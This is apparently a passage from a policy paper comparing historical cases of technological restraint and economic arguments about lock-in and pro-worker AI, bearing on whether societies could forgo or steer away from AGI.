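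The list also can't be used to estimate how often restraint succeeds, because Maas looked for cases of restraint rather than sampling all the technologies that people tried to refuse. Even if all 160 cases were real successes, the success rate would be 80 percent if people had made 200 serious attempts, but only 8 percent if they had made 2,000. Maas points to a bias in the other direction, since the weapons that states dropped are much less well known than the ones they built, and some left no public record. Nobody knows how large either bias is, but the list can still show that restraint happens and suggest why.

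Motives are also hard to establish. The United States never built the 10-gigaton bomb planned by the physicist Edward Teller, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It probably gave up little, since existing bombs could already destroy any city. Maas warns against explaining every case this way. Once a state has abandoned a technology, people tend to assume that it would never have worked, even when the real reason was a treaty, public pressure or a quarrel between ministries.

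Restraint by one country may also leave the technology to others. A Soviet committee stopped OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and the internet developed in the United States instead. The United States abandoned work on a nuclear-powered cruise missile in the 1960s, but Russia has since tested one.

One of Maas's cases comes close to a choice between AI paradigms. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to applied computing, such as models of nuclear explosions. A public body had chosen specialised tools over a general form of AI. But the programme had missed its goals, so the agency was not giving up anything that worked.

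### Seven attempts compared

Seven cases follow, because a few examined closely are more informative than a long list of uncertain ones. They include successes, failures and two attempts still under way. The last case, renewable energy, is an attempt to redirect a technology rather than refuse it.

| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Visibility of violations | Who could defect | How long it held and what broke it |
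|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Cheap mass killing, but hard to aim | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Very low, because vaccine plants use similar equipment | Most states with modern biology | Treaty in force since 1975; the Soviet Union cheated from the start |
| Nuclear weapons | Very large | Protection by a nuclear ally | High for tests, lower for secret enrichment | Dozens of states | Treaty in force since 1970; three nuclear states never joined and North Korea left |
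| Human reproductive cloning | Small and slow | Fertility treatment, donors | Low unless someone talks | Clinics and laboratories in many countries | Since the late 1990s; no confirmed birth |
| Heritable gene editing | Small now, perhaps large over generations | Embryo screening | Low unless someone talks | Clinics and laboratories in many countries | One scientist broke it in 2018; most bans survived |
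| US encryption controls | Software exports and private communication | Weaker encryption, foreign products | Very low, because copying a file leaves little trace | Anyone with a computer | Decades, until personal computers and the internet |
| Mirror life | Possible factories for new drugs | Mirror molecules made by chemists | Uncertain | Perhaps a dozen states | Since 2024; nobody can break it yet |
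| Renewable energy | Cheaper power from fossil fuels, at first | Subsidies helped to create them | High | Every country | Since the 1970s; support has varied, but falling costs made it less necessary |

#### Weapons

There is hardly any inspection to enforce the ban on biological weapons. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and the treaty that followed in 1972 set up no inspectorate. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built an enormous programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992.

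The other parties stayed in the treaty after they learned this. They had lost little by complying, because the leading powers already had nuclear weapons and a germ can spread back to the army that releases it. A restraint can therefore survive a large violation if the violator gains no decisive advantage. An agreement to prevent uncontrolled superintelligence would not survive violations in this way, since a single one might be enough to create it.

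Nuclear weapons offer a much greater advantage. Maas counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so 71 to 76 percent of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal, although some had barely begun. Barnett and colleagues cite nuclear weapons as evidence that restraint fails, since many countries developed and stockpiled them despite international efforts to prevent this. These readings are compatible. Nobody prevented the invention of the bomb or persuaded the leading powers to give it up, which is discouraging for anyone who wants AGI never to exist. But most countries have gone decades without nuclear weapons while others have had them.

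Many of the countries that have forgone nuclear weapons had help. Germany, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection as a substitute for a bomb of their own. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances, and Russia later invaded. The nuclear powers also work to keep others out, even when they disagree about much else. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that Iran should honour its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In November, despite their divisions over Ukraine, Iran and trade, they and Russia's president announced agreements on nuclear risks, according to Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026). A similar system for AI might keep most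 countries from building AGI while a few kept it for themselves.

#### Cloning and gene editing

The birth of Dolly the sheep in 1996 showed that scientists could clone an adult mammal. Many countries soon banned human cloning, and no one has confirmed the birth of a cloned person. Few would-be parents needed the technique, and early attempts to clone animals mostly ended in miscarriage or deformity.

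Heritable gene editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting child can pass on. *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing* found that 75 of 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly permitted it. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. According to *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025), he served three years in jail and China changed its law, but he has since resumed gene-editing research without government support.

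He Jiankui's violation did not lead to a rush of imitators. But the world learned of it largely because he wanted credit, and a clinic interested only in a paying customer might have kept quiet. Parents who carry a genetic disease can usually screen embryos and choose an unaffected one, so most of them don't need editing. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) give this lack of medical need as a main reason to wait at least ten years, along with unproven safety and unresolved questions of ethics and governance.

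In 2026, lawmakers are restricting embryo editing while companies work to develop it. Japan's parliament passed a law in July to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies (Tuoi Tre News, *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'*, 2026). Origin Genomics, a New York company, is using cells to test its methods of repairing defective genes (Stein, *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*, 2026). One aim of a three-day meeting was to get investors talking to companies in the field (Undark, 2026). Even advocates concede that clinical use is not imminent (CRISPR Medicine News, *Start-ups reignite debate over CRISPR embryo editing*).

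The moratorium's supporters rely heavily on the risk of unintended genetic changes, and that argument will weaken if the technique improves. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (June 2026), Knoepfler discussed new work at Columbia University on a more precise method of editing human embryos and still asked for a temporary moratorium. If editing became safe, its opponents would have to rely on objections such as inequality and eugenics, which experiments could not settle. Similarly, people who had justified a pause on AGI only by saying that nobody knew how to control it would need other arguments if someone found a way.

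#### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades the American government treated strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. This did little harm while the main users were armies, spies and banks. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program that gave strong encryption to anyone with a personal computer, and copies soon spread abroad. The government then proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials unscramble messages with keys kept in reserve. Hardly anyone wanted to buy it, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of its export restrictions.

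Barnett and colleagues say that the Clipper Chip and the export controls on encryption collapsed within five years. That is roughly right for the Clipper Chip, but the export controls were much older. They failed once many people wanted encryption and could copy it for almost nothing.

The United States wanted to keep strong encryption from foreigners and preserve its own access to messages, not to give up encryption itself. Barnett and his co-authors also cite Britain's early nineteenth-century ban on exporting industrial machinery, which smugglers defeated, but Britain was keen to use the machines at home. Both policies resemble today's export controls on AI chips more than a society's decision to do without AGI, so their failure is weaker evidence against such a decision than it first appears.

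#### Mirror life

Many molecules of life come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and living cells use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would have all of them reversed. Ireland (2026) explains in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that human and animal antibodies might not work against it, antibiotics might fail, and the viruses that attack bacteria might not recognise it. It could then spread through crops, livestock and people with little to stop it.

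Scientists warned about mirror life as early as 1992, but the European Union, the United States and China still funded projects to develop it, some as recently as 2019. In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to the work and published a 299-page technical report, according to Noema's *The Doomsday Organism*. Some of them had tried to create mirror life before deciding against it, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. As of July 2026, no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism, and experts think that making one would take another 10 to 30 years.

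Here people are attempting restraint before anyone has a product to sell or a job to lose. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), from a Geneva foundation that brings scientists and diplomats together, describes an alternative that offers at least some of the benefits. Chemists can already make individual mirror molecules, which may work well as drugs because they break down slowly in the body and tend to escape the immune system. This lets researchers pursue much of the medical value without making anything that reproduces.

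It is difficult to decide where research should stop. Laboratories have already built mirror enzymes that can copy mirror genetic material, and other biologists are trying to assemble an ordinary cell from scratch. Neither project is meant to create mirror life, but together they could make it much easier to create. The main missing part is a mirror ribosome, the machinery with which a cell builds proteins. At the Geneva meeting, Gérard Escher, an adviser to GESDA, preferred narrow red lines to a global framework that tried to anticipate every danger. Narrow red lines allow more useful research but also let researchers get closer to the prohibited step.

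Few binding rules yet restrict the creation of mirror organisms. In July 2026 the United States Government (2026) barred federal funding for creating them, as part of a policy on dangerous biological research. It also acknowledged that stopping such research at every American organisation would need a new law. Universities that take federal money must report privately funded work of this kind, but companies that take none are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders as steps towards stronger government action.

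Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help contain an outbreak, but inspectors would also want to find the laboratory before it made the organism. One participant in Geneva asked how other countries could hold the capable ones to account if only twelve had the resources for this research. Two speakers replied that broad benefit can sustain compliance, as it did with the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-depleting chemicals. Restraint on mirror life may hold for a similar reason, because a mirror bacterium would threaten its makers as much as anyone. However, that restraint has not faced a serious test, since nobody can currently make such a bacterium.

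### Substitutes and slow advantages

According to Barnett and colleagues, restraint fails when a technology has quick, overwhelming advantages and no good substitute. This rule fits most of the seven cases. The advantages of cloning and gene editing come slowly, and most parents have alternatives. States that renounced biological weapons had other weapons. Strong encryption had no good substitute once people began to bank and shop online, and the controls on it failed. But only encryption and nuclear weapons clearly meet the rule's conditions for failure, and two cases are a small test. The nuclear result is also mixed, since some countries built bombs but most that considered it did not.

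Sweden is probably the hardest of these cases for the rule. It had a serious nuclear weapons programme and was close to the Soviet Union and outside NATO, yet it gave up the programme in the 1960s and remained rich and independent. Barnett and his co-authors could answer that Sweden quietly expected American help in a war and so had a substitute. They may be right, but if an unwritten hope of help counts as a substitute, it is hard to think of a country without one.

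Drago calls the claim unfalsifiable because of answers like this. It could still be true, though, because a refused technology's advantages sometimes really are small or slow to arrive. Cloning, for instance, would be a slow way to overtake a rival.

One could test the rule by looking for technologies that well-informed people at the time expected to bring a decisive advantage within ten years, and for which they knew of no comparable alternative. If every country able to build one of them had held back for fifty years, the rule would be false. If a single country held back that long while its rivals went ahead, and it did not fall far behind them, that would refute only the narrower claim that no society can safely refuse alone. Maas's list might contain such cases, but finding them would take archival work on what governments believed before they decided.

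Using the past this way is also difficult because adopted technologies get years of investment that reveals and increases their advantages, while refused ones do not. Adopted technologies will therefore look more decisive in hindsight, even if the refused ones seemed equally promising at first.

The rule also treats substitutes as something a society either has or lacks. Barnett and colleagues mention that people who give up nuclear power can still burn coal, oil or gas, or build dams. They do not consider that governments can pay to develop a substitute where none exists.

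### Making a substitute: renewable energy

A government can pursue differential technological development without a ban, by speeding up a safer technology until people have less reason to use the dangerous one. Drago's main example is renewable energy.

For a long time fossil fuels had no good rival for most purposes. Solar panels were so expensive that their early buyers were mainly space agencies, which had few other ways to power a satellite. Governments then funded research and subsidized panels that few customers would have bought at full price. From 2000, for instance, Germany guaranteed owners of new solar panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years. Manufacturers, increasingly in China, built bigger factories and learned to waste less material. Costs fell, more people bought panels, and the added sales paid for further improvements.

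The price of solar panels has fallen by roughly 20 percent each time the total number ever made has doubled. Suppose a new technology follows the same pattern and starts out costing three times as much as the old one. After five doublings, a 32-fold increase in total production, its cost has fallen to 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent, of the starting level, so it is slightly cheaper than the old technology. Until then, somebody has to cover the difference. After that, buyers have a financial reason to choose it and the subsidy can end.

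This works only if costs fall quickly enough. If each doubling of production cut the cost by 5 percent instead of 20, the same technology would need about 22 doublings, or a four-million-fold increase in production. Few governments would wait that long. The gap would also be harder to close if the old technology improved. Supporters of a safer technology therefore need evidence about how fast it improves, and early on they may have to guess.

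Renewables produced about a third of the world's electricity in 2024. Drago says they provide close to half, which is nearer their share of generating capacity. That share is higher because solar panels and wind turbines stand idle much of the time. But new solar and wind power is now often the cheapest option, and many buyers choose it without caring about the climate.

Germany went against the market when it guaranteed high prices for solar power, overriding what most electricity buyers would have chosen. A Texan company that builds a solar farm today because it expects a profit is following the market, but solar power costs less now partly because German households paid higher bills twenty years earlier. Some of the fall in cost would probably have happened anyway, because satellites, calculators and remote houses without a power line also used solar cells, but it would have taken longer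 with such a small market.

Subsidising a substitute has a great advantage over a ban in a competitive world. A country that forgoes a profitable weapon has to resist temptation for as long as the weapon remains profitable. Once a substitute is cheaper, competition helps to spread it, and nobody has to catch violators. But favouring one technology does not eliminate another, as the enormous amounts of coal the world still burns show. Subsidising tool AI alone therefore could not keep AGI from being built anywhere.

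Drago hopes for something similar in AI. A technology that harms people creates what he calls a "countermarket", because they will pay for protection from it. Workers who fear replacement would pay for AI that keeps them useful. But Drago sees a problem with timing. Industrialisation began long before climate change became dangerous, which gave engineers time to develop alternatives. Workers can pay for tools only while they still have incomes, so the countermarket for tool AI could shrink just as people need it most. General AI models are also improving rapidly, which makes them harder to compete with than coal.

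### How AI compares

Maas identifies several features that helped past restraint. Development took a long time, its payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing profitable to sell along the way. Sometimes a single institution controlled the work, or the public disliked it. He finds these features missing or weaker in AI, and thinks AI also lacks many of the features that made coordinated weapons bans possible. The factors in the table are somewhat more mixed.

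- *Advantage forgone: poor.* Companies can sell general models at every stage of development, so they earn money long before they reach AGI. A country that refused such models would probably notice the loss within a few years, above all in software and cybersecurity. Refusing autonomous agents in courts or schools would cost much less.
- *Substitutes: mixed.* Tool AI can already help with many tasks that an agent might take over, such as diagnosing a fault in a machine. It is a poor substitute where waiting for a person's decision defeats the purpose, as it might in defending a computer network against a fast automated attack.
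- *Visibility: good for training and poor for use.* Training the most capable models takes large data centres that need a lot of power and are hard to hide. Inspectors would still have trouble telling from outside what the computers were doing. Running a finished model takes far less equipment, so a ban on using one would be about as hard to enforce as the encryption controls.
- *Possible defectors: fairly good for now.* Fewer companies can train the most capable models than there are states that have considered nuclear weapons. Cheaper chips and better methods will let more companies do so. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone with suitable computers can run it.
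- *Duration: unknown, with a high risk of early failure.* The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, five years before the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons opened for signature, so a channel can come before an agreement. By itself it restrains nobody. Copying is the likeliest cause of failure, because thieves can carry off a finished model as a file, while a country that steals the design of a nuclear weapon still has to produce the uranium or plutonium.

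## Market failure and lock-in: whether markets select the better paradigm

A country that could hold back AGI would still need a reason to overrule its own companies and customers. If buyers generally end up with the AI that serves them best, the paradigm that wins in the market should usually be the better one. Economists give two main reasons to doubt this. A technology may win because it was early or lucky, then stay ahead because so many people already use it. A company may also profit from a choice that makes society as a whole poorer.

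### Arthur's model of competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) shows how luck can decide such a contest, using a model from his working paper *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The model covers technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them, because users discover faults, engineers fix them, and workers learn the necessary skills. Arthur's simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets ahead by chance, the other becomes dangerous, and soon everyone drives on the same side, though nobody could have predicted which.

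In the model, people replace an old machine one at a time, in random order, and choose technology A or B. Half prefer A and half prefer B. Suppose each person gains 10 from the technology they prefer or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adopter of the one they choose. If A has 30 adopters and B has 20, someone who prefers B gets 10 + 2 = 12 from B and 8 + 3 = 11 from A, so they choose B. If A has 45 adopters and B still has 20, that person gets 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 from A, so they choose A instead.

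People who prefer B choose A when 8 + 0.1n_A is greater than 10 + 0.1n_B, where n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters of A and B. That happens when A leads by more than 20 adopters. From then on everyone chooses A, so its lead keeps growing. Likewise, everyone chooses B once it leads by more than 20.

Until then, each new adopter raises or lowers A's lead by one with equal probability, just as each coin toss raises or lowers the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on it. The contest ends when either side leads by 21. A's probability of winning is its distance from the losing limit divided by 42, the distance between the two limits. A therefore wins with probability 21/42, or one half, from an even start, and (7 + 21)/42, or two thirds, if it starts 7 ahead. An evenly started contest lasts 441 adopters on average (21²), so a lead of seven early adopters can double A's odds of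 winning, from 1:1 to 2:1, in a contest that involves hundreds.

This is path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on the order of early events. It ends in lock-in, where switching to the rival is no longer worthwhile, even if the rival would have been better.

In the example, neither technology is better overall. The result is more worrying if one of them has more room to improve. Suppose everyone gets 10 from A at first and only 8 from B, but each adopter of A adds 0.1 to its value, while each adopter of B adds 0.3. The first buyer chooses A because it gives them more, which widens A's lead for the next buyer, so every later buyer chooses A for the same reason. After 100 buyers, A gives the next one 20, whereas B would have given 38 if the same people had chosen it.

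In the same example, a government that wants to help B would spend far less by acting early. At the outset it could pay the first buyer 2 to take B, the second 1.7, and so on down to 0.2 for the seventh, for a total of 7.7. After that, B would be the better choice without help. Once 100 people have taken A, the first buyer of B would need 12 and the next 39 would need gradually less, for a total of 246. A small subsidy at that stage would achieve nothing. Arthur therefore advises a government with a clear favourite to support it early, but he concedes that it may be hard to tell how good a technology will eventually become and expensive to explore many unknown ones.

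Arthur's model leaves out some ways markets avoid this trap. He assumes nobody owns either technology. A company that owned B and knew how much it would improve could sell to the first seven customers at a loss and earn the money back later. AI companies do own their models, and many have investors who will wait years for a profit.

Arthur also points out that some technologies become less attractive as they spread. The more dams a country builds, the worse the remaining sites are, so hydroelectric power usually shares the market with other sources. General AI models could face a similar limit if their popularity raised chip and electricity prices enough to make smaller, specialised models better value.

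Arthur notes that if people care how many others will adopt a technology, a belief that it will win can make it win, even if there was little reason for the belief. For example, programmers who expect every company to use general agents will learn to work with them, which makes the agents easier for companies to adopt.

### Nuclear reactors

Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water cools the core and slows the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Other designs use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, or gas and graphite. In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), the economist Robin Cowan argues that light water came to dominate although people considered it inferior to other designs. The US Navy had adopted it early and developed it heavily to power submarines. When a market for civilian reactors appeared, it already had a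 large head start over designs that were not yet ready.

This fits Arthur's model well, except that the head start came from a government body rather than from chance or customers. That body chose light water for its own purpose, and power companies inherited the result. The case is therefore hard to use as an argument for public direction of technology. An army that bought large numbers of autonomous agents could affect the civilian market in the same way, without anyone asking what hospitals or schools needed.

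It is also unclear whether light water was the wrong choice. Its rivals never accumulated as much operating experience, so comparing the finished designs is unfair to them, and we can only guess what they might have become. Canada built heavy-water reactors that worked well, but Britain spent decades on gas-cooled ones, several of which were years late, before it turned to light water.

### When lock-in is a mistake

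The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis accept that early events often have lasting effects. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), they ask when those effects amount to market failure and distinguish three degrees of path dependence.

- *First degree: harmless.* The hands of some early clocks, including one in Florence cathedral, turned anticlockwise. The other direction had won by about 1550, and nobody is worse off.
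- *Second degree: regrettable but unforeseeable.* Suppose people had chosen the VHS video format over its rival Beta, and Beta had later turned out to have far more potential. They would have reason for regret, but they had made the best choice they could with what they knew.
- *Third degree: avoidable.* People knew that another option was better, and had some workable way to get it, but still ended up with the worse one.

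An error is a market failure only if it could have been avoided, and Liebowitz and Margolis think such errors are very hard to demonstrate. People who lose from a bad standard have a reason to look for a way out. If nobody can arrange a switch for less than it would be worth, keeping the standard is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, which Arthur and others had presented as clearly worse than a later design.

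The objection works against anyone who assumes that a dominant technology must have beaten a better one. But it makes market failure rare partly by definition, because any obstacle that people fail to overcome can be counted as not worth overcoming. Governments can sometimes coordinate a change more easily than private citizens can. For example, in 1967 the Swedish state moved all drivers to the right-hand side of the road on the same morning. No driver could have switched alone, and paying individual drivers a little to switch would only have caused accidents.

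With AI, the hard question is what anyone could have known. If people discover in 2040 that a network of specialised models would have served them better than AGI, Liebowitz and Margolis would call the choice regrettable but not a failure, unless somebody could have found out earlier at reasonable cost. They discuss a later model of Cowan's in which finding out earlier is possible, because each trial of a technology improves it and reveals how good it is. A planner who counted the benefit to everyone would try the less popular option more often than private buyers, who each care only about their own result. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that such a failure could, in principle, be remedied.

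This is probably the most defensible version of the lock-in argument for AI. It requires only that a government pay for enough serious trials of the alternatives for people to find out which paradigm is best, not that the government know the answer in advance.

### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, described a similar process within AI research in her essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). An idea wins this lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available computers and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas.

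Her main example is the neural network, a program that is made of many simple connected units and learns from data. Today's language models are very large neural networks. Researchers had most of the basic ideas by the end of the 1980s, including a practical way to train networks with several layers. But a neural network requires an enormous number of simple multiplications, which are best done all at once, and the computers of the time mostly did one operation after another. Those computers, and the programming languages that AI researchers used, were better suited to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules.

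The chips that neural networks needed came from the video game market, where players wanted better graphics. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers trained a network of comparable size on three machines fitted with graphics chips.

Neural networks therefore spent more than two decades at a disadvantage that had little to do with their merit. They did eventually win, which suggests that lock-in in AI need not last, but they won because of a lucky accident. Ideas that never had such luck are hard to count. Hooker also worried that pursuing other approaches was becoming more expensive, because companies now design chips specifically for the arithmetic that neural networks use. Someone with a very different idea may have to wait for new hardware or pay for it. AI that writes code could reduce some of this expense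 by making it easier to adapt unusual methods to existing chips.

If AI research is locked in, we would expect researchers to explore fewer approaches than before. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos measured the variety of topics in a large collection of AI papers and found that it had stopped growing. Papers with authors from private companies were less varied and more influential than academic ones, and they concentrated on methods that need a lot of data and computing power. But the study predates ChatGPT, so it does not cover how the boom in language models has changed research.

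More recent figures mostly describe who does the research. In slides for a World Bank talk, *Not All Is Well with AI* (2026), Acemoglu uses 2023 data to attribute 57 percent of AI research to industry alone, 26 percent to industry and universities together, and 12 percent to universities alone. Industry hired close to 70 percent of new American PhDs in AI in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004, according to figures that Acemoglu and colleagues cite. Industry's large role makes a narrowing of research more likely if companies all chase the same customers, but these figures do not measure how many approaches are being explored. A few companies could in theory explore more approaches than many universities that follow the same fashion.

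Even clear evidence that AI research has narrowed would be ambiguous, because researchers also converge on approaches that work. Large general models have improved so quickly that it would be strange if most researchers had ignored them. A lack of money for modest trials of other approaches would point to a market failure. The American government spent close to $3 billion a year on AI research and development between 2022 and 2024, which is far too little to compete with the leading companies but could pay for many such trials.

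### What lock-in would mean for AI paradigms

Lock-in is weaker when progress on one technology also helps its rival. Suppose that in Arthur's model each adopter adds 0.1 to the value of the technology they choose and 0.06 to the value of the other. B's supporters then switch only when A leads by more than 50 adopters, rather than more than 20 without this spillover. A contest that starts even lasts about 2,600 adopters on average instead of 441, and a head start of 7 adopters raises A's chance of winning to only 57 percent.

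Tool AI benefits from advances in general models. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians runs on a large language model, so it can improve whenever such models do, even if their developers were aiming at AGI. One model can often serve as both an agent and an adviser, so there is probably little technical lock-in between the two. However, customers who have adopted an agent may find it hard to switch back to an adviser if they have dismissed the staff who would act on its advice.

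Approaches that share less with the leading paradigm are more vulnerable to lock-in. A method that needed different chips, or the "society" of small specialised models that Belova and colleagues propose, would gain much less from money spent on ever larger general models. Early public support is therefore easier to justify for research on such approaches than for products that put a person in charge of an existing model.

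### Pro-worker AI

Markets might also choose badly without any lock-in, if buyers and developers gain from the wrong things. Acemoglu and colleagues make this their main argument in a February 2026 paper. They define pro-worker technologies as those that "make human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

Acemoglu and colleagues explain that expertise earns a good wage when people need it and few have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days, while a controller needs years of training. They sort technologies into five categories to see how each affects this scarcity.

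| Category | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting: speeds up a worker's existing task | An electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Uncertain, because higher output may lower the price of the work |
| Capital-augmenting: improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
| Automating: takes over the task | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
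| Expertise-levelling: lets less trained people do the task | A clip-on sensor that measures blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
| Task-creating: produces work that did not exist | Fibre-optic networks, which people must plan, install and maintain | Rises |

In their scheme, only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940, and argue that without such new work, automation would have taken a much larger share of national income away from labour.

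Some companies already build pro-worker AI for their own reasons. Couriers for Chinese delivery platforms often have to phone customers to get into a building, and hearing-impaired couriers completed fewer orders and got more bad reviews. In 2024 one platform added a simple tool that converted between text and speech. The gap in reviews closed, and the hearing-impaired couriers, who tended to have more experience, began to outperform the others. The platform built the tool without anyone correcting a market failure first, so the dispute is about whether companies build too little of this kind of AI.

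### Why the market might build too little of it

Acemoglu and colleagues identify three causes of underinvestment: misaligned incentives, path dependence and an ideology that favours automation.

The misaligned incentives include a company's wish to pay its workers less. Suppose a worker earns $40 an hour but could earn only $25 elsewhere, perhaps because the employer has a very profitable product that depends on what this worker knows. Economists call the extra $15 a rent. If software can do the same work for $35, the company saves $5 an hour by buying it, but the worker loses $15. Society loses $10, because it spends $35 to free labour worth $25 elsewhere. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that companies do aim automation at tasks where workers earn high rents. Managers may also automate to weaken a union, even if the software is no more productive than the people it replaces.

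This failure occurs only within a certain range of costs. If the software costs $20, society gains $5 an hour from automation, although the worker still loses $15. If it costs $45, the company doesn't buy it. As AI gets cheaper, a job may enter the range where automation is profitable but wasteful and later leave it, so the failure may be temporary for any one job.

An earlier book by Acemoglu and Johnson warned of "so-so" automation, such as self-checkout machines that displace cashiers without working very well. In *Are Acemoglu and Johnson right about AI?*, Joshua Gans makes the related point that companies find it hard to reorganise around AI and so adopt it only where the gain is large. General models have improved rapidly since then, which supports Gans on the size of the gains, but the distortion remains where wages and the cost of software are close.

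The way AI companies earn money creates path dependence. The leading companies have learned to sell automation software to large businesses, and they may see pro-worker tools as a threat to those sales. Start-ups often hope that one of these companies will buy them, so they build what it would want. In his World Bank slides, Acemoglu adds that large technology companies lack the specialised knowledge needed to build good tools for nurses or electricians, and that there is no proper market for the high-quality data such tools need.

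The third cause is a belief among AI researchers that building machines able to outdo people at everything is the highest goal of their field. This belief can influence where researchers and money go, but it is odd to call it a market failure by itself. If pro-worker tools were more profitable, investors with no interest in AGI could profit by building them. The belief would have to combine with something else, such as a shortage of competitors, for that opportunity to go unused for long.

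Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that no authoritative estimates of the direction of AI exist, and they rely on anecdotes for their claim that much of the current effort goes into automation. One version of their abstract says that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but the National Bureau of Economic Research version says only that they "may lead to underinvestment".

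Acemoglu and colleagues also consider explanations that don't involve market failure. Pro-worker tools may be less profitable because they are less useful. Or companies may expect AGI within a few years and see no point in building tools it would replace. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt that AGI is close, but general models have advanced so much since February that this explanation deserves more weight than they gave it.

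### Gans's criticism

Gans responded to the paper in a blog post, *wtf is pro worker ai*. He shares the hope that technology will make incomes more equal but finds a contradiction in the paper's definition. A technology that expands what workers can do usually spreads a skill to more of them, which makes the skill less scarce and tends to lower what it earns. Universal schooling, for example, ended the high pay of the few who could read and write. By the paper's standard, schooling had mixed effects on workers, yet hardly anyone would call it bad for them.

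Acemoglu and colleagues can reply that "mixed" does not mean undesirable, and they say the same about technologies that fail their test. This answers the charge of inconsistency. It also means that a technology that isn't pro-worker can be better for society than one that is, so a government cannot decide from the definition which AI to support.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes this point in *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor* (2026). It argues that living standards rise largely because people find ways to do old tasks with less labour, and that the standard proposed by Acemoglu and colleagues would have favoured a better hand tool for planting seeds over the tractor. The comparison is unfair to them, because they do not want to stop automation, but it is a reasonable warning to officials who might treat "pro-worker" as meaning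 "good".

The two sides would agree on the facts about smartphone navigation but judge the outcome differently, depending on whether they count the new jobs or the value of a driver's skill. The AEI post lists GPS among the inventions that created work, since it helped launch ride-hailing and delivery apps. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that ride-hailing opened driving to many people who did not know the streets or own a taxi licence, but they do not call it pro-worker, because it made the old drivers' knowledge worthless. The average driver earned 67 percent as much as the average American worker in 2000 and 55 percent as much in 2018.

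Gans's more important objection is that economists should begin with a specific market failure, such as the price of fossil fuels leaving out the cost of pollution. He grants that Acemoglu and colleagues "spend a little time" on what the market gets wrong in AI, but he sees no clear link between that analysis and their nine policies, which he calls a "laundry list". The AEI repeats the objection and adds that plans built around today's jobs could leave less room for new kinds of work.

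The objection is stronger against some of the policies than others. The table matches the main ones to the problems they might solve.

| Problem | Policy | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| American taxes weigh more heavily on hiring people than on buying software | Tax both equally at the margin | Closely |
| People get nothing when AI learns from their work and then competes with them | Legal ownership of one's expertise and creative work | Closely |
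| Companies do too little research on how people and AI can work together | Public grants and prizes | Fairly closely |
| Start-ups build what dominant companies want to buy | Stricter control of mergers | Loosely, since new competitors might also sell automation |
| Managers automate to capture workers' rents | A greater say for workers | Loosely, since stronger workers may also earn higher rents |
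| Licensing rules stop nurses from doing work that AI would let them do | Looser licensing | Closely, but the government caused the problem |

The tax bias is specific enough to meet Gans's standard. A tax on wages has the same effect as the $15 rent in the earlier example, because it makes a worker cost the company more than the work costs society. Equal taxes would also leave the choice of technology to buyers. But Acemoglu and colleagues mention the tax bias only when discussing the remedy, not in their account of the market's failure, so Gans is right that the paper fails to connect the two.

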